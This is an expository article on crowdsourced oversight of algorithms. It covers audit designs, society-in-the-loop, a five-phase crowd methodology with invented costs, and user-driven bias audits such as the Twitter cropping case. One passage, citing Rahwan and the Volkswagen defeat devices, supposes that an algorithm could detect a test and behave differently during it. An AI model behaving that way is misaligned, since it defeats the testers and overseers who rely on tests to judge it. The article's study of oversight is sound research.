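# Crowdsourced human oversight of algorithms

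## What does it mean for a crowd to oversee an algorithm?

Crowdsourced oversight of algorithms means asking many people to examine how an automated system behaves. The system may be anything that sorts or decides, such as a search engine, a tool that screens job applicants or a program that crops photographs. The organisers recruit people through an open call, an online platform or an existing community. Some are strangers paid a small amount for the work. Others already use the system, have been harmed by its decisions or know the field in which it operates. The organisers then have to combine what these people saw or thought into a finding about the system.

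Crowdsourcing, more broadly, means giving a job to a large, loosely connected group instead of to employees. Much of it uses microtasks, such as labelling a picture, which are short, repeatable, need no special training and can be done by many people in parallel. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific pay crowdworkers to do them.

Much of the debate about this kind of oversight concerns who should be in the crowd. People often conflate three claims: that people of different backgrounds judge differently, that a mixed group finds more problems, and that its verdicts are more correct. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, judgments can differ by age or nationality without the mixed group finding more problems or reaching more correct verdicts.

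### Algorithm audits

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithm's behaviour, usually from its inputs and outputs, to find harmful or unlawful patterns. The method owes less to accounting than to research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent CVs, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and compared the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed to do the same to internet platforms, and described five designs:

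- Code audit: researchers obtain the algorithm's code and examine it directly.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers ask users what they did and saw on the platform, or have them share records of it.
- Scraping audit: a researcher's script sends the platform repeated queries and saves the responses.
- Sock puppet audit: researchers write programs that pose as users, often through false accounts.
- Crowdsourced audit: researchers recruit real people to act as the testers.

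Reading an algorithm's code seldom settles much about how it behaves. A large ranking system is built by a team of engineers, its output depends on personal data, and no single line of code shows that it discriminates. Even after Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what part of it did.

Sandvig and colleagues favoured the crowdsourced design, partly for legal reasons. It differs from the sock puppet design only in that the testers are people rather than programs posing as users. In 2014, they considered the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a serious threat to anyone who sent automated traffic to a platform without permission. Paying people to run the same tests appeared legal, a distinction they themselves called absurd. Surveys of users also avoided this risk, but people misremember what they saw, and a sample with too few poor or minority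 users cannot reveal how a platform treats them.

Hired testers were expensive, and using volunteers was one way to reduce the cost. The closest thing to a working example was BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel seller Priceline reported their bids for hotel rooms and whether Priceline had accepted them. Members pooled these reports and came to allege that the "average bid" Priceline posted on its own pages as advice was probably false.

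Auditors also differ in their relationship to the company, and a crowd can work for any of them. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, it contracts with someone else to do so. In a third-party audit, outsiders with no such contract, such as academics, journalists or campaigners, examine the system, often without the company's help. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, credits academic and civil-society groups with pioneering methods for inspecting algorithms, but notes that these groups routinely struggle to carry them out.

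### One supervisor or many

Human oversight, a broader term than audit, covers any arrangement in which people watch an automated system and can correct it or get someone else to. People usually picture a single overseer, the "human in the loop". Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives this person two functions. The first is to catch mistakes, as when an operator notices from a photograph that a credit-scoring system has turned down an adult because someone mistyped her age. The second is to be accountable for the outcome, since there is not yet a way to punish an algorithm. How well operators catch mistakes is an empirical question, and Rahwan writes only that "it is hoped" a drone's operator would spot a misidentified civilian.

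A lone supervisor can catch errors that show up in a single case, but discrimination often shows up only across many. To tell whether an applicant's race led to a refused loan, for example, someone has to compare many applications. Personalised platforms make such patterns harder to detect because each user sees only their own results. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of YouTube's "reply girls" of 2012, women who showed their cleavage in video thumbnails and marked the videos as responses to popular topical clips. One such recommendation after a political video means little, but it would be a problem with the platform if the recommender did this to everyone who watched political news. This example was an extrapolation, and nobody had measured the effect.

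Watching a system in ordinary use can also reveal behavior that doesn't appear in tests. Volkswagen fitted cars with "defeat devices", which let them pass an emissions test and then pollute on the road, and Rahwan warns that an algorithm could likewise detect a simulated test and behave differently during it. He proposes continuous monitoring under real conditions, which he expects to be partly automated. People who already use the system can do some of this monitoring.

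A crowd usually examines an algorithm's decisions after they have taken effect, and it cannot override them. It also lacks the accountable person found in the human-in-the-loop model, since no single member of a crowd of five hundred will take the blame. A crowd that examines a system's general behaviour and a supervisor who can stop a particular decision are therefore poor replacements for each other.

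### Who the overseers are

Crowdworkers are quick to recruit and will do the tasks they are given. But *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) points out that they do not necessarily resemble the system's users, and that they encounter it through structured tasks outside their own lives. Everyday users also lack technical training in auditing, but they encounter the system where people normally use it. Affected people bear the consequences of the system's decisions, whether or not they ever use it. Domain experts, such as doctors reviewing a diagnostic tool, have professional knowledge of the field but may not know how the software works.

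One person can have several of these roles. Small business owners who used Yelp, and whose income depended on it, banded together to check whether its review filter penalised firms that did not advertise with Yelp. Latanya Sweeney, a researcher, studied online advertising after a Google search linked her own name with an arrest record. Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones, according to teaching slides from Penn HCI.

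Crowdsourced oversight varies in who directs the work as well as in who does it. In a conventional crowdsourced audit, each worker carries out part of the researchers' plan, often without knowing what the plan is. Shen and colleagues contrast this with "everyday algorithm auditing", in which users choose what to investigate and build on one another's results, as Twitter users did when they tested the site's image-cropping algorithm for racial bias.

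### Three jobs for a crowd

Overseers of any kind can do three quite different jobs, and a crowd that is good at one may be bad at another.

A crowd can search for an algorithm's failures. The search succeeds if one person finds a serious fault, even if ninety-nine others find nothing. The group's result is all the different faults its members find, so two people who find the same fault have wasted some effort.

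Members of a crowd can supply data from their own use of an algorithm. They need not notice anything wrong or hold any opinion, because the organisers look for the pattern afterwards, but they do need to differ in the respect under study. Shen and colleagues cite two examples. Robertson and colleagues used a survey and a browser extension to look for partisan bias in Google results. In an early audit using crowdworkers, Hannak and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk users as testers to find out whether shopping sites steered different customers towards different products or charged them different prices.

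A crowd can also judge cases, with the organisers showing its members an output or a decision and asking whether it is correct, fair or offensive. If one person disagrees with ninety-nine others, someone has to decide who is right. Asking several people about the same case is useful here, because one person's verdict doesn't show how many others would agree.

*Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants* (2011), by Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues, shows that searching and judging can diverge. The study recruited 48 university students with little or no programming experience to test a program that sorted messages into four topics (computers, religion, cars and motorcycles) with 85% to 88% accuracy. Participants had ten minutes with each of four sets of just under 200 messages. They worked alone on one set, and on the other three they could see the marks left by one, six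 or eleven earlier testers.

| Earlier testers | Errors found, all sources | Errors left | Crowd's marks that were right | Errors the crowd passed as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 15.8 | – | – |
| 1 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 88% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 91% | 8.2 |
| 11 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 94% | 6.9 |

Participants found between ten and twelve errors themselves each time, and the crowd found the rest. Increasing the number of earlier testers from six to eleven nearly doubled the labour but uncovered only 2.3 more errors. The gains were limited because each set contained about 28 errors and crowd members kept finding the same ones.

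This redundancy wastes effort in the search for errors, but it may also protect the testers' judgements. The six testers overlapped so little that when one of them wrongly passed an error, usually nobody had contradicted the mark. Among eleven testers, a majority could overrule it. Shinsel and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the numbers in the last column.

There are limits to how far this study's findings generalize. Its answer key was the newsgroup where each message had originally been posted, but no such key exists for whether a caption demeans someone. The participants and the crowd were all university students, so the experiment varied the number of testers but provides almost no evidence about the effects of their diversity. One earlier tester had performed almost three times as well as anyone else, so a few very good testers may be more useful than a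 larger crowd. The researchers left this person out of the crowd because that tester's work would have left the new participants with little to do.

### The case for crowds, and a first doubt

The main argument for bringing in a crowd is that experts test only the hypotheses they think of. Shen and colleagues describe a case from earlier research by Holstein and colleagues, in which a product team spent many months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system. After release, the team learned that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team had missed this fault because it was looking for other problems, not because the fault was technically obscure. People with other backgrounds or other pictures easily came across it. Some failures are even harder to foresee because they arise only when people use a system in ways its developers did not expect.

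This argument applies only to searches for faults in which the overseers choose what to examine. A crowdworker who runs twenty queries from the organisers' list can test only what the organisers thought to include. The evidence is also one-sided, because it consists largely of cases where users found something. It does not show how many faults the same users missed or how many the internal testers had already fixed.

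The first doubt is whether lay people can judge reliably, since they may be inconsistent or hold the very prejudices they are supposed to detect. Even on the simple question of whether a message was about cars or motorcycles, participants in the 2011 experiment disagreed with the crowd of eleven about four times in a ten-minute session. Describing pictures of people is more contentious. *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues) warns that crowdworkers who do this are liable to stereotype the people in the pictures, and major datasets for training image-captioning systems came from this sort of work. Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) evaluated a crowdsourcing method for identifying stereotypes in the crowd's own annotations. A crowd asked whether a caption is prejudiced may therefore share the prejudice, which earlier crowds may have introduced through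 the training data.

The doubt matters much less when the crowd is searching for failures, because a prejudiced tester can still find a real one and the organisers can check it themselves.

### Society-in-the-loop

The most ambitious version puts a whole society in the supervisor's place. Rahwan calls it society-in-the-loop and sums it up as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where HITL stands for human-in-the-loop. A pilot who watches an autopilot serves a goal that everybody on board shares, but an algorithm that steers millions of driverless cars affects people whose interests conflict, because some ways of making passengers safer put pedestrians at more risk. Before anyone can supervise such an algorithm, society has to agree on how to trade values against each other (security against privacy, or one notion of fairness against another), who gets the benefits and who bears the harms. This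 agreement is the algorithmic social contract, named after the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, in which people accept a ruler's power on certain terms. People then supervise the algorithm by checking whether it meets the agreed terms.

Rahwan presents this as a goal still to be reached and lists several obstacles. Lawyers and ethicists cannot always state their expectations in a form that engineers can build, and engineers cannot always explain what their systems do in terms that lawyers and ethicists can assess. Harm to third parties is hard to measure. Rahwan also considers the journalist Walter Lippmann's objection that no citizen can be well enough informed to judge every question of policy. He grants much of this, but replies that the public has another role in shaping the values against which society measures its experts, and that experts cannot dictate those values alone. His own group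 had gathered more than 30 million decisions from the public about dilemmas facing driverless cars, but these were views on imaginary crashes and did not involve supervising a car on the road. He also expects society's feedback to work at the pace of legislation, which is far too slow for a system's daily decisions.

Researchers who want a method they can use soon have therefore proposed a substitute. They would use microtasks to recruit people with diverse perspectives and values, and have this crowd simulate society. Nobody elected these people, so how well they represent everyone else depends on whom the organisers recruit and what tasks they set.

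## How is an oversight exercise set up and run?

*Modular oversight methodology* (Kyriakou and Otterbacher, 2024) turns the idea of a simulated society into a five-phase procedure: preparation, recruitment, inspection, review and decision. It is mainly for software developers and companies, although a public body or a firm that only uses an algorithm could also commission an exercise. The paper is conceptual and leaves it to later research to test whether the procedure works and whether it can handle large systems. The practical evidence comes from smaller projects in which Kyriakou and Otterbacher's research group in Cyprus tried out parts of the idea.

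### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, a "test oracle" is a way to check whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, the tester can simply work out the salary by hand. A program that describes a stranger's photograph in ten words has no test oracle, and testers call this lack the "oracle problem".

Testers have found partial ways to expose a suspicious output when nobody knows the right one. In differential testing, they give the same input to several programs meant to do the same job and look at where the outputs differ. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a known way and check that the output changes as it should. For example, if a tester lightens the background of a portrait, the words describing the person should stay the same. Neither method can establish whether an output is demeaning, since several programs may share a stereotype and apply it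 consistently.

Kyriakou and Otterbacher propose using a crowd in place of the missing oracle, which they call a "testing socio-oracle". The name is a little too strong, because an ordinary oracle gives one answer, whereas they want people whose views and values contradict each other.

### The system on trial

Most of the group's own work concerns image taggers, programs that take a picture and return a list of words describing it. Developers can rent a tagger over the internet and build it into their own product without seeing how it works. Any bias in the tagger spreads to every product that relies on it.

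*Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) audited six commercial taggers on pictures of people and found evidence of gender and racial bias. A later audit by Kyriakou and other colleagues found that some services that infer emotions from faces were more likely to label Black people as angry. *Person, Human, Neither*, by Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, used 597 portraits to test whether taggers describe the people in them as people. One reason to test this was that in 2015 Google Photos had labelled a picture of two Black people "gorillas". Google's remedy, announced in 2018, was to remove the tag.

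To illustrate the methodology, Kyriakou and Otterbacher imagine a company that is building a system for choosing among job candidates and is considering using another firm's tagger in it. In the following example, which adds invented details to their case, the company wants to run 300 applicants' portraits through the tagger and have crowdworkers from three regions of the world judge the tags.

### The five phases

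Preparation involves the most decisions, and Kyriakou and Otterbacher consider it the most important phase. The organisers are the developers and any other stakeholders they regard as crucial. (The paper calls these people, not the crowd, the "overseers".) They first agree on the standard that the crowd will apply, which includes the system's aims, the relevant ethical principles and the laws of the places where the system will operate. Together these make up a small version of Rahwan's algorithmic social contract.

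For the ethical part, Kyriakou and Otterbacher point to principles in the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, such as fairness and the prevention of harm. They also suggest that organisers start from human behaviour and ask how people act in a comparable situation, which norms guide them, and which of those norms should apply to the algorithm. A human recruiter looking at a portrait is not supposed to write "chubby" in the notes, so the organisers in the example might rule out tags about weight.

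Rahwan wanted society to negotiate the contract, but in this exercise the organisers write it and the crowd applies it. This makes the exercise feasible for a company with a deadline. However, if the company leaves age discrimination out of the contract, workers are not asked to check the pictures for it.

The organisers also choose the platforms, the number of workers, the diversity factors to recruit for and the budget, which depends on the task's length and complexity. They choose the metrics to follow, which in the example could be the share of images whose tags the workers from each region find unacceptable. Then they design the task, including the instructions, the order of the steps and any materials, such as a varied set of portraits. Kyriakou and Otterbacher recommend using microtasks.

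The wording of the task affects what organisers can learn from the answers. A yes-or-no question such as "Would any of these tags be inappropriate in a job application?" gives answers that are easy to count. If workers can also comment in their own words, they may raise something new, but then someone has to read and sort several thousand comments. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach for Identifying Potential Stereotypes in the Collected Data* (2024), Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues collected both fixed-choice answers and free tags from people describing pictures of other people, so that they could assess whether the free tags matched stereotypes about gender, age and body weight. Organisers could use the same design to check for prejudice in their own crowd.

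In the last part of preparation, the developers connect the tagger and the crowdsourcing platforms, usually through interfaces that let one program send requests to another. They also plan how to manage the risks from any component likely to behave unexpectedly.

In the recruitment phase, the organisers open the task to workers who fit the chosen diversity factors and begin paying them. The organisers also monitor the make-up of the crowd from this phase until the end of the review.

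In the inspection phase, workers judge the tagger's output while the organisers monitor the metrics. This lets the organisers notice problems while the task is still open, such as hardly anyone over fifty taking part.

The review phase begins once the workers have finished. The organisers analyse all the answers, both the numbers and the written comments.

Kyriakou and Otterbacher allow the organisers to recruit again up to this point if the observations are insufficient or are not representative of what the exercise is meant to examine. The organisers may then change the diversity factors, bring in different workers and repeat the task.

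In the final phase, the organisers alone decide what is wrong with the algorithm, if anything, and produce reports using the metrics they agreed on during preparation. They may ask the developers for a fix. In the example, the company could filter out the offending tags or drop the tagger and look for another. If no fix is possible, someone using the system can still contest and override an individual output.

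As in the example, a company can run the exercise before it has built anything, when a bad component is easy to abandon. Kyriakou and Otterbacher also envisage exercises during development, shortly before release and for as long as the system is in use, because new data and new users can change its behaviour.

### The discretion to recruit again

Kyriakou and Otterbacher do not say how many observations are enough, or how organisers should check whether they are representative. Sometimes the answer is obvious. If a region was supposed to supply 900 judgements and has supplied only 500, the organisers need more workers from it.

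Changing the plan after seeing the workers' judgments is riskier. Suppose workers in two regions object to the tags on 10% of the images they judge, and workers in a third region object to 40%. With equal numbers from each region, the crowd objects 20% of the time. The organisers might decide that the third region is not typical of the company's applicants and replace its workers with more people from the other two. The objection rate would then drop to 10%, although the tagger has not changed.

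This need not involve bad faith, since the company may really have no applicants from the third region. But a reader of the final report could tell a correction from a convenient choice only if the organisers had set the rules for further recruitment during preparation and published the results of every round. Kyriakou and Otterbacher require neither, which is a serious gap because the company is auditing its own system in the main case they describe.

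### Choosing the mix

Kyriakou and Otterbacher call this way of managing the crowd diversity-in-the-loop. It is their practical approximation of Rahwan's society-in-the-loop. The organisers choose diversity factors, monitor how the recruited crowd is distributed across them, and adjust its make-up during the exercise. Opinion pollsters similarly set quotas for age and sex, but they normally keep the same quotas throughout.

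Kyriakou and Otterbacher distinguish two kinds of diversity, following earlier work by Giunchiglia and colleagues. Observable diversity, which they mostly call "objectual", covers sex, race, ethnicity, national origin, age, physical features and membership of formal organisations such as religious or political groups. Functional diversity covers attributes that take longer to recognise, such as technical ability, organisational role, social and cultural background, personality, cognitive ability and values.

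They are not entirely consistent about the boundary. In other passages they call the two kinds objective and subjective, and give a person's perception of fairness as an example of a subjective factor. Income counts as functional in the longer list because it is part of someone's social background, but it is not subjective.

The word "observable" also fits a face-to-face group better than an online crowd. Organisers cannot see a remote worker's age or values, and usually know her age because she entered it in a form. The practical difference is that asking about age takes one question, while asking about values takes a questionnaire, whose items people in different countries may understand differently.

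Organisers will therefore be tempted to use age, sex and country as proxies for outlook, but these can miss relevant differences in experience. Kyriakou and Otterbacher cite research by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people who had attended a bail hearing tended to think it less fair for judges to consider a defendant's juvenile criminal record when deciding on bail.

There is no standard list of factors. Kyriakou and Otterbacher think that an exhaustive one is impossible, and that researchers still have to work out even a basic set. They advise organisers to choose factors according to the system and the purpose of the exercise. For the job-portrait tagger, organisers could sensibly start with age, sex and ethnicity, because a bad tag could hurt people on those grounds, and with experience of recruitment, because people who have it know how such tags might influence hiring. Experience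 of being turned down for jobs could also matter.

The factors also overlap. If most of the workers from one region are young men, a difference that appears to be regional may be due to age or sex. To separate these explanations, the organisers need people in every combination, and the number of combinations grows fast. Three regions, two sexes and three age bands make 18 groups. Recruiting this way produces a mixed crowd, but it doesn't show whether a mixed crowd does the job better.

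### Who is on the platforms

Organisers can only recruit the people a platform has, using the filters it provides. Kyriakou and Otterbacher name Mechanical Turk, Prolific, Clickworker and Appen as common choices. The mix of regions, ethnicities, ages and occupations differs between platforms. Some have few workers from particular regions. Others cannot fill equal quotas for sex or age once organisers also filter by something else, such as country. Some do not let organisers select by socioeconomic status.

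Kyriakou and Otterbacher suggest combining several platforms to get a wider pool, though a person with accounts on two platforms could take part twice and be counted as two people. Organisers can also start the task with their own screening questions to learn what a platform does not record, but workers who guess which answer will qualify them for paid work have a reason to give it, even if it is untrue.

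Combining platforms still misses people who use none of them. This matters most when the system affects those people. A 58-year-old warehouse worker whose portrait goes through the tagger when he applies for a job may never have heard of Prolific. If the organisers instead recruit someone of his age and nationality from the platform, they get a person comfortable enough with computers to earn money from online tasks, which may well affect how that person judges software.

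Likewise, recruiting in three parts of the world produces a crowd of online workers from those regions, all of whom read English if the instructions are only in English. Their judgements may differ less between regions than those of other residents, so an organiser could wrongly conclude that people across the regions agree about the tagger. To include other residents, the organisers would have to translate the task and recruit through job centres, trade unions or community groups, which is slower than opening a task on a platform.

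### Adding experts to a lay crowd

When a system calls for domain experts, such as doctors for a medical system, Kyriakou and Otterbacher would have them work alongside the lay crowd in the same simulated society. They do not specify how many experts to include or whether an expert's judgement should count for more than a lay member's.

In an earlier outline of the method, the two researchers preferred to involve a team of experts from several disciplines, people whom the system affects, and members of the public whom it does not affect. They applied this to COMPAS, a tool that courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Experts would inspect the test results and check whether the tool complied with the law and with ethical guidelines, while a group such as ordinary citizens would help look for socially harmful behaviour. This gives each group a task that suits it and keeps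 affected people separate from the general public, a distinction that organisers can easily lose when they recruit everyone through the same platform.

The simplest way to find experts is to filter a platform's workers by occupation. Kyriakou and Otterbacher note that this produces a more specialised crowd without lengthening the tasks. The alternative is to engage a panel and give it macrotasks, which require specialist knowledge and can take hours. In an afternoon, but not in 20 seconds, a recruiter could compare how the tagger describes similar applicants of different ages and think about what an employer would do with the descriptions.

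Expertise can also make a fixed task harder. Doctors who label medical data for AI systems often rely on an overall feel for a case that they cannot fully put into words, and how they work in the clinic may not match the labels that developers need. A recruiter might object that the importance of any single tag depends on the job. Involving such experts before the organisers settle the wording of the task would help.

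The organisers must then decide whether the experts see all the material or only what the lay crowd has flagged. Sending only the flagged images saves a lot of expensive expert time. However, the experts will never see an image that the crowd wrongly passed, so the organisers cannot learn what the experts would have noticed on their own.

### What the group has built

The group tried parts of this approach before Kyriakou and Otterbacher published the full procedure. *OpenTag* (2020) presents a platform where a user uploads an image and several taggers generate tags for it. The user sees the sets of tags side by side, and researchers can study how people perceive them and use the data for further audits of the taggers. This resembles differential testing, except that a person interprets the differences.

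OpenTag users choose what to test, but an organiser who relies on whoever submits a picture has little control over who is in the crowd.

In 2021 the group tried deliberate recruitment in a feasibility study of whether microtasks could produce a sufficiently diverse pool of material for judging the fairness of image taggers. The hypothetical scenario involved software that analyses professional profile photographs. Because judgements of fairness are subjective, the researchers set out to recruit workers from three distinct regions, and they developed a framework for analysing the diversity of the images these workers provided. Judging the fairness of the taggers was left for a later phase. In the terms of the 2024 methodology, the study covered preparation and recruitment, so it did not test whether a crowd from three regions would find more faults than a crowd from one.

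A larger project, KeepA(n)I, developed the idea into a working prototype. According to CYENS's *KeepA(n)I* project page, the Cyprus Research and Innovation Foundation was to provide €200,000. CYENS, a research centre in Nicosia, coordinated the work, with the company Algolysis as its partner. The project aimed to help developers detect social bias in an application's input data and output. It ended on 30 June 2024, and the team showed the prototype to stakeholders on 22 July, as the Open University of Cyprus reported in *KeepA(n)I Project Successfully Concludes, Showcasing Innovation in AI Bias Detection*.

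Christoforou, Nicolaou and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting platform in *KeepA(n)I*. It lets people with different interests in a product examine an image tagger that the product relies on. A crowd answers descriptive questions about which stereotypes appear in the tagger's output, and normative questions about whether a particular crowd finds them problematic in the setting where the product will be used.

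Separating the descriptive questions from the normative ones is probably the most useful idea in the project. Suppose a tagger adds "attractive" to portraits of young women much more often than to those of young men. Workers in all three regions might agree that it does this and that the tag is unacceptable in a hiring tool, yet disagree about whether it would matter in an app for sorting holiday photographs. An organiser who asked only "Is this output biased?" would get mixed answers, and could not tell whether the workers had noticed different things or held different values. The organisers can also check many of the descriptive answers themselves, for example by counting how often the tag appears for each sex, but they have no such check on the normative ones.

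Christoforou and colleagues discuss a use case with diverse stakeholders to show who could benefit from the platform. This is a reasonable way to introduce a tool, but it does not measure how many stereotypes a crowd catches or misses. To measure that, the researchers would need a tagger with known faults or a second method to compare with the crowd.

### What an exercise costs

Crowd labour is cheap in the invented example. The organisers want three judgements of each image from each region, so 300 images require 900 judgements per region and 2,700 in total. At 20 seconds per judgement, the work takes 15 hours. At $15 an hour, the workers' pay comes to $225 before platform fees.

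A fourth region adds another 900 judgements, 5 hours and $75. Recruitment experts cost much more. Suppose the organisers hire three at $60 an hour, and each spends a minute on an image because they are asked to consider how an employer would use the tags. Judging all 300 images takes them 15 hours in total and costs $900, four times as much as the lay crowd from three regions. If they judge only 60 images that the crowd has flagged, they cost $180.

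| Design (invented figures) | Judgements | Hours | Pay before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three regions | 2,700 | 15 | $225 |
| Four regions | 3,600 | 20 | $300 |
| Three regions, plus three experts on 60 flagged images | 2,880 | 18 | $405 |
| Three regions, plus three experts on all images | 3,600 | 30 | $1,125 |
| Three regions, with three judgements from every combination of sex and three age bands | 16,200 | 90 | $1,350 |

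The bottom row shows why organisers tend to settle for a few diversity factors. Each of the 18 groups has to judge every image three times, which makes the exercise six times as expensive as the basic version. The platforms also may not be able to supply all 18 groups.

Organisers can overestimate how many people they have heard from if they look only at the number of judgements. If each worker judges 30 images, which takes ten minutes, the 900 judgements from a region come from only 30 people, and one unusually strict worker accounts for 30 of them. To compare regions, it would be better to have 90 people in each region judge ten images apiece. Total pay for judging stays at $225, but if every worker also needs two paid minutes to read the instructions, the cost of that reading rises from $45 for 90 workers to $135 for 270.

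These figures exclude the organisers' time. Someone has to agree on the contract, obtain 300 portraits with permission to use them, connect the tagger, check the quality of the answers and read the comments. Two days of a developer's time would probably cost more than the basic crowd. If the review shows that the crowd was unsuitable, a complete second round costs another $225 in pay, and the organisers have to check the answers again.

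## What do lay people and experts each find?

Users have found some of the best-known faults in algorithms without organisers, recruitment or a budget. Shen and colleagues gathered 15 cases of this everyday algorithm auditing. They started with prominent cases they already knew and found the rest by searching news and social media, where audits that found nothing would rarely appear. In one case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations when the message addressed people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who couldn't read Persian would have missed the error. Other users tried their own phrases and found the same error for some other nations.

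### Four audits on Twitter

In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues examined 17,984 tweets from four audits of this kind. They sorted 1,800 by hand according to what each one contributed, such as a hypothesis, evidence or a link to a news story. They then trained a classifier on these tweets to sort the full set, with 88% accuracy.

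The largest audit concerned how Twitter cropped photographs for previews. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a screenshot to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the wide picture showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the two halves, the preview still showed him.

Other users ran their own tests. One put photographs of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, so that the algorithm had to select one of them. It selected McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the reason might be McConnell's red tie, since Obama's was blue. A user swapped the ties, and the algorithm selected McConnell again. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs, and one wrote a program to post the comparisons systematically.

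These tests were a sensible way to rule out rival explanations, but they could not measure the bias. Obama's and McConnell's faces differ in more than skin colour, and people are more likely to share a shocking crop than a dull one. Yee and colleagues later tested the model more rigorously and, as Li and colleagues report, measured its disparate impact on racial and gender groups. Their results confirmed that a disparity existed. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before using it but had missed what its users found. It removed the algorithm in May 2021.

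In an earlier complaint about the same algorithm, in January 2019, a user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a news photograph had cut off the heads of both women and kept the heads of both men. Few people joined in, and Shen and colleagues could not explain why. Users did too little testing to show whether the crop was an accident or part of a pattern.

Users of ImageNet Roulette, a website that went online in September 2019, illustrated a fault its creators already knew about. The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford knew that ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, contained offensive labels for people. They built the site so that anyone could upload a photograph and see how a model trained on the dataset would label the person in it. Users posted the results, some of them racist or sexist, and supplied more than a thousand vivid examples of the fault. The site closed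 after about two weeks. Some 600,000 images were then removed from ImageNet, which Li and colleagues attribute to the project and the attention it received.

On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others described similar experiences. Two days later New York's financial regulator said it would investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. After about a year and a half, the regulator reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women and blamed the trouble on poor management of the card's launch. The journalist Liz O'Sullivan objected that the regulator's method fell far short of the standards of modern algorithm auditors.

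The couples' stories could not show whether the credit limits were biased against women. A wife who received the higher limit had little reason to post about it, and spouses who file taxes together may still have different credit histories. Goldman Sachs replied that it did not collect or consider gender, but that did not rule out bias, because other facts about an applicant can stand in for gender. Someone had to examine the applications, including those from people who never complained, to find a pattern.

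The remaining audit concerned Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old European paintings. Users noticed that it turned people of colour into white people. Its developer later apologised in the app's description and explained that the training portraits had mostly shown people of European ethnicity.

| Case | Tweets | People posting | Tweets offering evidence | What became of the accusation |
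|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 10,160 | 9.7% | Later statistical tests found a disparity |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 2,286 | 52.4% | The site's makers knew of the fault beforehand |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 1,226 | 72.5% | The developer acknowledged it |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 1,687 | 3.7% | The regulator found no unlawful discrimination |

The percentages in the fourth column don't reliably measure the quality of an audit. Li and colleagues counted a tweet as evidence even if its author was only joking that ImageNet Roulette had correctly identified him as a clown, and many Portrait AI users shared their pictures without intending to audit anything. The low figure for Apple Card is informative, however, because only about 90 tweets described anyone's experience of the card, while about 2,000 passed on news or drew attention to the case.

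In each audit, the typical participant posted once, and only 6% to 14% posted more than once. The few who posted most were often lay people only in a loose sense. Going by their Twitter profiles, seven of the ten most prolific contributors to the cropping audit had a background in research, science or technology, as did six of the ten for ImageNet Roulette. Few of those who tested the cropping tool knew much about such algorithms, but a programmer who can automate a test is hardly a typical user. These audits therefore show what experts in algorithmic bias missed, but they are weaker evidence of what people without technical training would have found by themselves.

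### Faults that one person can prove

Two audits of rating websites, both described by Shen and colleagues, help explain why some accusations hold up better than others. Booking.com asked guests to rate several aspects of a hotel and calculated an overall score. Angry guests who chose the lowest option for everything found that the score was 2.5 out of 10. They could barely talk to one another on the site, but each could try different combinations of answers and see the same minimum. A researcher who had also noticed the minimum as a guest later confirmed it with a formal audit, and Booking.com eventually lowered it to 1.

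The business owners who accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise were far better organised. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether they would stay visible. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded, and the case eventually failed for lack of scientific evidence.

The Yelp group was larger and more motivated, so neither factor explains this difference. A Booking.com guest could see every input to the score and the score itself. A Yelp owner saw reviews disappear after a sales call, but could not see how many disappeared from similar firms that had bought advertising or that Yelp had never called. Some users suggested that Yelp's filter might instead have removed the reviews because their writers looked inauthentic. Everyday users can prove a fault that is fully visible on one person's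 screen, but they can usually only raise a suspicion when the fault is a difference in how people are treated.

### How users search

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched how 23 ordinary people looked for faults in algorithms, a process that famous cases don't reveal. The researchers chose them from 65 volunteers to get a wide mix of backgrounds, but twice as many women as men took part, and none of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative.

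Each participant first spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers started by assigning searches they believed would return biased results, such as "librarian" (mostly white women) and "thug" (mostly Black men). Participants usually spotted the bias the researchers had in mind and often pointed out others. For instance, many noticed that disabled people were absent from pictures of weddings. Participants then made up their own searches.

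This part of the study resembles a comparison between lay people and experts, and the lay people did well. But the participants knew they were looking for bias, and the researchers assigned only searches where they expected to find it. Without unproblematic searches, the result cannot show how often people would have raised a false alarm.

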